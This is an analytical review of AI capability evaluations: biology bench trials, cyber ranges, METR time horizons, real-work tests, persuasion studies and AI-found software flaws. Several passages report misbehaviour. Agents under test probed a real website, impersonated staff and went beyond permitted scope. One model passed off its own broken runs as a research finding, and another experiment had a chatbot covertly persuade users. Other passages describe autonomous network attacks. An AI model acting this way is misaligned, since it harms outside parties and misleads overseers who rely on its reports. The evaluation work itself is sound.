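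The case for description is strong, but comparison is still necessary. Random assignment can deal with differences between people if a trial has enough participants. Without an internet-only group, Hong and colleagues could not have known that most of their participants' success in cell culture was not due to AI. Nobody would have discovered the faulty advice about cloning without notebooks and transcripts. A large trial can collect both kinds of evidence.

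The two trials also show how hard it is to choose a task. The Los Alamos team recommends one that almost nobody can finish without AI, because otherwise there is little room for a model to help. But if hardly anybody can finish with AI either, the trial ends up like Active Site's, in which nine of 153 people succeeded. Dividing the task into separate segments is a good solution, because it produces useful data even when few people reach the end.

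### Reports of greater success with newer models

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2025, gives a more worrying account. It states that people without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of the protocols it had scored would work, but the 4.7 figure applies to writing protocols, not to carrying them out at the bench.

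Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success became almost five times more likely, which treats an odds ratio of 4.7 as a risk ratio. If 20% of people had written a feasible protocol without a model, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54% did so with one, a risk ratio of 2.7.

Transformer also quotes the institute's internal finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to models. This can be consistent with the Active Site trial, where some beginners also succeeded at hard tasks, including some who had only the internet. To estimate uplift from the institute's studies, readers would need to know how many people succeeded in each group. UK AISI said it aimed to release more of its results on laboratory work.

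Nobody appears to have published a bench trial of similar size with 2026 models. Newer tests mostly examine models working alone. Turner, for example, describes an exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out part of a laboratory workflow in simulation, with harmless organisms. Such a test can show whether the model plans and interprets experiments well, but it doesn't involve a beginner who has to perform them.

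### Should trials test beginners or experts?

Some people who work on biological risks think Active Site tested the wrong group. Trained people know what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer and already have the manual skills, so a better model should help them before it helps beginners. If so, a trial with beginners would give a late warning, because models might by then have been helping trained people for years. Some past attackers were also trained. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with scientific degrees, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

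One reply is that beginners far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 100 million adults with no training in biology and 100,000 biologists with doctorates, and that one person in a million in each group would attempt a biological attack. That gives 100 beginners and about a one-in-ten chance of even one expert. An expert would have to be 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a beginner for the two groups to be equally dangerous. An expert could well have that large an advantage if a beginner's chance of success is one in a million, but not if it is one in a hundred. The strength of this reply therefore depends on how likely beginners are to succeed, which a bench trial helps to measure.

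Another reply is that experts need less help because many already know how to do the work, but people with some expertise can still lack one particular piece of knowledge, which a model may supply. Aum Shinrikyo had trained members and still failed when it tried to use biological weapons.

There is little direct evidence on whether novices or experts gain more from models at the bench. In OpenAI's 2024 planning trial, biologists with doctorates gained more than students did, but neither gain was statistically significant. In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much the models helped with cell culture, but nearly all participants were near the bottom of the experience scale, so the trial was unlikely to detect one. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and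 MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This suggests that experienced researchers, like beginners, get less help from AI at the bench than at the desk.

Trials with experts are harder to run. Two biologists with doctorates may have very different skills, so small groups can be unequal even after random assignment. Researchers could instead compare each expert's performance with and without a model, as METR did with its programmers. Each expert would do two similar tasks and use a model for only one, but the tasks must be equally difficult.

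Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, lists further obstacles in an essay for METR. Expert teams are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and work closer to real weapons needs more oversight. He thinks researchers should start piloting such trials now. Active Site also thinks its method could be extended to doctoral students.

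Anthropic's threat model for people with a basic technical background falls between the two sides of this dispute. A trial with recent biology graduates would fit it better than one with professors or complete beginners.

Researchers could make the conditions more realistic. Active Site's participants could read online forums but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging. A real attacker could ask a stranger for advice under some pretext. Letting both groups do this would keep the comparison fair, except that the stranger might use a chatbot to answer the internet-only group.

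### What a bench trial costs and how long it takes

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to Righetti's essay for METR. He gives a cost of $2.9 million for one written test, LAB-Bench, and estimates $0.4 million for another, the Virology Capabilities Test. Testers can rerun a written test on each new model, but Righetti argues that this advantage is short-lived because models now beat experts on most such tests within months.

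Detecting a near-doubling of the trial's 6.6% success rate, with 80% power, would take about 400 people per group. At the trial's cost per person, that would be roughly $10 million, though the real figure would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed. Righetti considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money, since the trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year.

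Time is the more serious problem. AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's participants were working in the lab. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants partway through, the second only for the last few sessions. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, so its results already described older models.

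Righetti proposes running bench trials about twice a year, alongside written tests for each release, to check how well the written tests predict what people can do. He also suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, with new participants joining as new models appear. He acknowledges that the plan works only if a company can correct a mistake. A company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back weights people have already downloaded.

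In a related proposal, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using a few large trials to find the exact points at which a model helps or misleads people, then turning those points into tests that are easy to run on every new model. The SecureBio and RAND team did something close to this when they identified a decision that many beginners had got wrong and checked how 2026 models handled it. Such tests are more likely to measure practical help than questions experts invent, because each one starts from a failure that happened in a laboratory.

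Safeguards also take time to develop. Righetti thinks recent classifiers for blocking dangerous requests probably took months, and he urges companies to build them before a trial finds large uplift. A company that waited for such a finding would have to delay its next model or sell it for months without adequate protection.

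## Tests in which the model acts through tools

Agent tests are much faster than bench trials because the model does the task itself, so testers don't need to recruit participants. Testers can also repeat the test on each new model. The results show whether a model can act on what it knows, but they don't measure uplift, because the model works alone.

### How an agent test works

A program called a scaffold connects the model to its tools. In most tests, it runs the following loop:

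1. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser.
2. The model writes a command.
3. The scaffold carries out the command and shows the model the result, which may be an error message.
4. The model chooses its next command in light of that result. The loop continues until the model declares the task finished or uses up its budget.

The commands act on a task environment, such as a copy of a software project, a folder of data or a network of virtual computers. Testers normally reset the environment after each attempt so that every attempt starts from the same state.

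A test's budget limits the time, money or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that the model can use. If the budget is too small, the test can miss something the model is able to do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated attack in which models got further as their budgets grew. The best model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

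Testers also differ in how many attempts they allow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of public cyber tests, shows that AISI averages over single attempts, while OpenAI counts one of its simulated networks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The two organisations' percentages are therefore not comparable.

The easiest way to score an attempt is to have a program check the final state, for example whether the model obtained a hidden piece of text. Such checks are consistent, but they can measure the wrong thing. In CyberGym, a test built on 1,507 past software flaws, a model must use one particular flaw to make a program crash. Epoch suspects that models lose marks for causing crashes in other ways, because the instructions do not clearly rule those out.

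Testers can also give credit for milestones. AISI divided the attack in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, into 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Opus 4.6 therefore scored about three-quarters as high as Mythos Preview on milestones, but zero on the final state. Milestones show progress before a model's first success, so they are useful for forecasting. The final state is the better guide to what a model can do today, although an attacker may do damage before reaching the end.

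Some work, such as a chart or a research plan, has no final state that a program can check reliably. Testers then need human judges, who are slower and may disagree with one another.

Any agent test lets testers check directly whether the model completed a task, such as writing a working program or breaking into a system. With a written test, readers have to assume that a model that describes a task well could also do it. Readers of an agent test must still infer that the model would succeed outside the test environment, which is a matter of external validity. That inference depends on how the environment differs from the real setting, so a good report lists the differences.

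### Attacks on simulated networks

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack may take dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an entire attack.

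| Range | What it imitates | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Opus 4.6: 0 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10; Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a later version |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | GPT-5.5: none; later version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A better-protected network at a company doing sensitive research | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: every completed run; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

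The results for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report on AISI's follow-up tests. The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The later version's success on Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed, is further evidence of improvement.

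A failure on a range can also mislead. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI announced the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to success. The models therefore had to find weaknesses that nobody had planted. When designers plant a route, they know that a solution exists, and a model may succeed partly because it is good at puzzles with solutions.

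The models received only the objective of gaining administrative control of a research division's computers. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which puts its success rate on this network above about 78% at 95% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is therefore mostly about how closely the network resembles real ones.

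AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. They apply more directly to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a closed model that Anthropic had released about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. The two performed about equally well on three new ranges, and neither completed AISI's hardest range.

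### What the simulated networks lack

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to an attack in progress. AISI had also switched off one set of Windows security features that worked poorly in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

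A configuration error made the task easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer computers meant to block them. A model that could solve the network with this error might have failed without it, and only repeating the test on a corrected network can show whether it would have.

The absence of defenders from a test may matter most when the attack is long. If an attack takes 32 steps and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each one, an attacker who would otherwise always succeed would succeed only 0.95³² ≈ 19% of the time. With a 2% chance at each step, the figure would be about 52%. These numbers are invented, and a careful attacker might be harder to detect than a model that has no reason to hide. But even a 19% success rate could be serious if an attempt costs a few hundred dollars and the attacker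 can choose among many companies.

Other differences could make real networks easier to attack. Zero Energy was small and had no real users to make mistakes. It also had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in most organisations and often have known weaknesses. It ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations now rely on cloud services, which may be easier or harder to attack. We can't say whether all these differences together would raise or lower the success rate.

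AISI also notes that larger budgets, better scaffolds or a human directing the agent could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. If a skilled attacker could break into the same network in a similar time, the models might mainly lower the cost and let more people try.

Simulated networks are also a poor test of how well a model handles systems that nobody has prepared for it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber capabilities, describes a test called FrontierCyber. This test comes closer to measuring that ability because the model has to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

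| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large at every level below Elite. Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on Easy than on Hard. Either there were too few challenges to separate the levels, or the labels do not match how difficult the challenges are for models. GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run of a difficult simulated network but failed on the Elite challenges, so success on such a network does not mean a model can break into every system.

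### METR's time horizon

Ranges differ so much that success on one is hard to compare with success on another. METR, which ran the trial with experienced programmers, puts different tasks on a common scale by measuring how long each takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

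Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on every task and has people do the same tasks to find out how long they take. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2.

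If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and b is 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. If b were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 12 hours, but the 80% horizon would drop from 3 hours to 45 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore more useful to someone who needs reliable work. Neither horizon measures how long the model itself works, since it may finish a 12-hour task in one hour.

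The horizon has grown quickly. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019), about 2 hours for o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Doubling every seven months is about 3.3-fold growth a year, but according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, growth has been closer to tenfold a year since 2024, which implies a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Metavert also reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure.

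The "at least" is necessary because the tests can't show where a model would start to fail if it succeeds at nearly all the tasks. The curve's halfway point then lies beyond the longest tasks, and small changes in the data or the formula can move it a long way. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its updated set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. By November the problem had worsened, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

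METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows what can happen when a model exceeds what a test's scale can measure. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can verify. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model. METR also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. These are informed judgements, but they depend partly on what Anthropic chose to share, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

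### Criticisms of the time horizon

The formula assumes that making a task ten times longer always makes it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a flexible curve relating the time humans take on a task to its difficulty for AI, using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was barely harder than a two-minute one. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Fithian's version also predicted held-out results better than the standard formula.

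The human times are uncertain too. METR takes the average time of the people who completed a task, and treats it as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The largest effects came from the following changes:

- Counting people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. People who give up have often already spent a long time, so leaving them out makes a task look shorter than it is.
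- A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every model's horizon, leaving the growth rate the same. But the trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look too short, and recent models' horizons would be too low compared with earlier ones. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

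These criticisms suggest trusting the trend more than any single value, but the choice of tasks limits what either can show. METR's set consists of software and research tasks, and METR itself stresses that it is important to define which tasks a horizon should represent. A 12-hour horizon for software therefore doesn't mean that a model could do 12 hours of an accountant's or a biologist's work.

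### Would the people who need the work accept it?

Even in software, work that passes automatic tests can be unacceptable to the people who have to use it. In SWE-bench, a well-known test, models fix problems in real software projects and automatic tests check the fixes. Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, rejected half of the changes that had passed, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months*. They objected to the code's quality or said it broke the project's conventions. If that rate held generally, a model that passed 80% of the automatic tests would produce acceptable work only 40% of the time.

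Testers could address this gap by grading each change on whether a maintainer would accept it into the project. A model that met this standard only half the time could still produce a lot of usable work, especially if a maintainer could spot bad changes quickly.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders used a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

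Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this is "still a failed task". Every piece of work would have needed revision if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that mattered. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low token limit that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A checklist might deduct only a few points for this mistake, even though it would ruin the paper.

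A model that scores 65% may also save less than 65% of the time the work would take, because someone has to check all of it to find the faulty third, and correcting another author's mistakes can take longer than starting again. The models did better on clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement or picking up a style from examples.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. This again shows how much a result depends on the baseline.

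No model met the standard on any task, but this result is less discouraging given how the tasks were chosen. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If testers drop each task once a model masters it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. It would be useful to report the number of tasks removed over time alongside the average score.

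The November test also showed how poorly a general score can predict performance at work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. But on Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

One likely reason is that an index averages over different strengths. Lee breaks down the scores of the previous pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points overall and Fable 5.1 had 164, but Fable 5.1 led by three points in software engineering, while GPT-6 Astra held the record in mathematics. The two models scored the same on Epoch's real work in October, so a near-tie on the index sometimes goes with a tie at work, but we can't tell when from the index alone.

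The November models ranked in the opposite order on another test of professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. Safeguards lowered both models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and research on AI alignment, and the legal and financial tasks gave no credit for partly correct work. Epoch's 17-point gap therefore shows which model did better at the kind of work Epoch does, rather than a general difference in quality.

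The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare an agent's work with a paid professional's work on the same freelance project and decide whether a client would accept the agent's version. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

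Part of that rise may come from a better scaffold. The Decoder reports that agents in the newer test had up to 24 hours for each project and a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first then revised it. The newer test is a fair test of what current systems can do, but comparing its results with the original 2.5% does not show how much the models themselves improved.

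All these tests are expensive because they rely on human judgement. Epoch's November results are a reason for caution about using models as judges instead, because models rated their own work above better work by people.

### Simulated laboratories

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by Turner, describes an exploratory test by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and then check whether the changes had worked. The job would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, and nobody guided it once a run had started.

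This test, unlike a question about a faulty protocol, requires the model to notice for itself that something has gone wrong. But a simulated experiment can fail only in ways its programmers included, so it may make laboratory work look easier than it is. Testers could measure the difference in difficulty by running the same harmless experiment in the simulation and in an automated laboratory.

The simulation also assumed a well-resourced, advanced facility, so a success would be most relevant to threats from a capable organisation with automated equipment. OpenAI has not yet set a level of performance that it would consider concerning.

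The same system card describes EUREKA-Bench, in which the model develops new methods for predicting biological results, such as the stability of proteins. The model produces software, so testers can measure the software's accuracy on data the model has not seen, without simulating a laboratory. They grade the novelty of the method separately. A good score would be direct evidence that the model can do this kind of computational research, though someone would still need a laboratory to use the predictions.

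### When a test reaches the real world

A test environment can fail to contain the agents being tested. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, during an evaluation by another organisation, Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch's live website for weaknesses and impersonated members of its staff. They did not access any private data.

The incident is better evidence of the agents' propensity than of their capability. They acted against a real organisation but did not get into anything private, so it is not evidence that they could defeat a well-protected site. It does show that running an agent only as a test does not guarantee safety when the agent is connected to the internet.

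Irregular had a similar problem with one of its cyber tests, described in its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Its engineers had invented a company as the target without realising that the name matched a real web domain. Nearly all the agents stayed inside the simulation, where they had been told to find the target, but in a handful of runs agents tried to get into the real domain. An agent may be unable to tell which of two targets with the same name is fictional, so the mistake was at least partly in the design of the test.

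AISI later reviewed 122 of its own test runs and found that agents had gone beyond the permitted scope in 10 of them. Of the 19 such actions, Claude Mythos 5 took 17, spread over 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent over a few days in July. Counting them as independent events would exaggerate how much we know about either model's propensity to exceed its permitted scope.

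Testers could prevent most of these incidents by cutting off internet access, but an agent that cannot look up a manual or download a tool may fail at a task it could do in ordinary use. A compromise is to provide saved copies of useful websites and allow connections only to an approved list of addresses, while a person watches for attempts to connect elsewhere.

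## Outputs tested directly in the world

Agent tests mostly take place in simulated networks and laboratories, so readers have to judge how closely the simulation resembles the real setting. Researchers can test some outputs more directly by showing an argument to a voter, running a file that should crash a browser, or making a protein from a model's design.

Outputs differ in how much work remains before they have an effect. An argument can have one as soon as someone reads it. Finding a software flaw has little effect until someone fixes or exploits the flaw, and a protein design has none until a laboratory makes the protein and someone finds a use for it.

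### Persuasion in one conversation

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model or a human persuader without saying which. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

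| Human persuaders | Points gained, compared with the control group | Models' lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

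The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false. The models' lead may therefore be smaller in spoken conversation, where people can't take in 300 words at once.

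The fourth experiment measured how much money participants donated. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm encouraged them to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but that ratio is less certain than it looks because the interval around the canvassers' 6.6 pence runs from 1.5 to 11.6. If Claude's lead of 14.7 pence stayed the same, the ratio would be about 11 at the bottom of that interval and 2.3 at the top. The lead is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

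Donations show directly whether the persuasion worked, so we don't have to guess from survey answers. But the researchers paid people to take part, while a real fundraiser must first find someone willing to talk for ten minutes. The participants also donated money they had only just received, and the canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces. Nobody tested whether Claude could persuade people to make a large or regular donation from their own income.

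When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither Claude's nor the canvassers' effect was detectable.

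### Eight covert weeks against one open conversation

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for other things. The researchers built a chatbot, which registered voters in three US states used for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups for eight more weeks. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second used a version that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third kept the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

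Over eight weeks, the covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. To make these figures easier to interpret, the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. The covert chatbot shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (interval from −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points (17 to 25). The covert effect is very small but probably real, since it was statistically significant on the full attitude scale, though only in a one-sided test.

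The two designs differ first in whether any persuasion takes place. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. The open conversation guarantees that everyone receives the message. The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to raise its message, and after five weeks only a third of its group had seen it. The researchers then gave all the groups economic news and suggested conversation topics. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, and it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

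Rarity explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. The effect per person reached was about 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured opinion immediately after the open conversation, but possibly weeks after a covert mention. In a separate experiment on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that took a positive view of it. The effect on opinion fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 in three weeks. If the open conversation's effect on opinions about basic income faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 after three weeks, roughly three times the covert effect per person reached.

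The covert message was also much weaker. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in an open one, and they appeared in the middle of a discussion about something else. Adding more of these brief mentions did not seem to help. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more.

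The 21-point figure is evidence of capability, since it shows what a model can do once someone is discussing the subject with it. The 1-point figure estimates what a company would gain by quietly giving its chatbot this instruction. Using the larger figure to forecast an election would assume that every voter has the conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The same caution applies to this result, since an advertisement can reach people who never asked to see it.

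Covert persuasion could have an effect larger than one point. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept it restrained to avoid arousing suspicion. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive or have it raise the subject more often, but people might notice. Even the restrained version seemed slightly more biased to its users than the ordinary chatbot did, and they were less willing to keep using it.

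Other features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject that is easy to bring up and that few people have firm views on. They did not measure how anyone voted in a real election.

### Software flaws found, reported and fixed

A report of a software flaw is also text, but other people can check it by running the software. It usually takes several steps for the report to make anyone safer:

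1. The model proposes a candidate, such as an input that makes the program crash.
2. A security researcher reproduces the problem, then judges whether it is a real bug and how serious it is.
3. The people who maintain the software decide whether the bug threatens its users, and write a fix.
4. Users install the fix.

Anthropic has used its Claude models to search open-source software and hired six outside firms to carry out the second step. Outsiders can follow the results on its dashboard and in its ledger. The table gives the totals Anthropic (2026) published for 2 November 2026.

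| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reported findings without an outside firm's check, so these stages do not form a simple sequence. Some maintainers had asked to receive everything.

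The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look serious for review, so the rate may not hold for the unreviewed candidates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The rate is therefore good evidence that the models find real bugs, but it doesn't show how many are new or worth fixing.

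Maintainers can be much stricter. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes how Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed Anthropic's reports on it. Of 34 reports, 19 did not describe security flaws and six described flaws of low severity. The other nine were still awaiting assessment, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Stenberg had thus accepted six of the 25 reports he had assessed.

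The 94.2% may still be right, since curl is one program and its reports may not be typical of those the firms reviewed. But a bug can be real without being a security flaw, and maintainers are usually best placed to judge the difference, so results they have judged are stronger evidence. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity.

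The number of fixes is also in dispute, with VulnCheck counting 217 and Anthropic's dashboard listing 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two and found that VulnCheck had counted only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's figure covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. It is the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have repaired.

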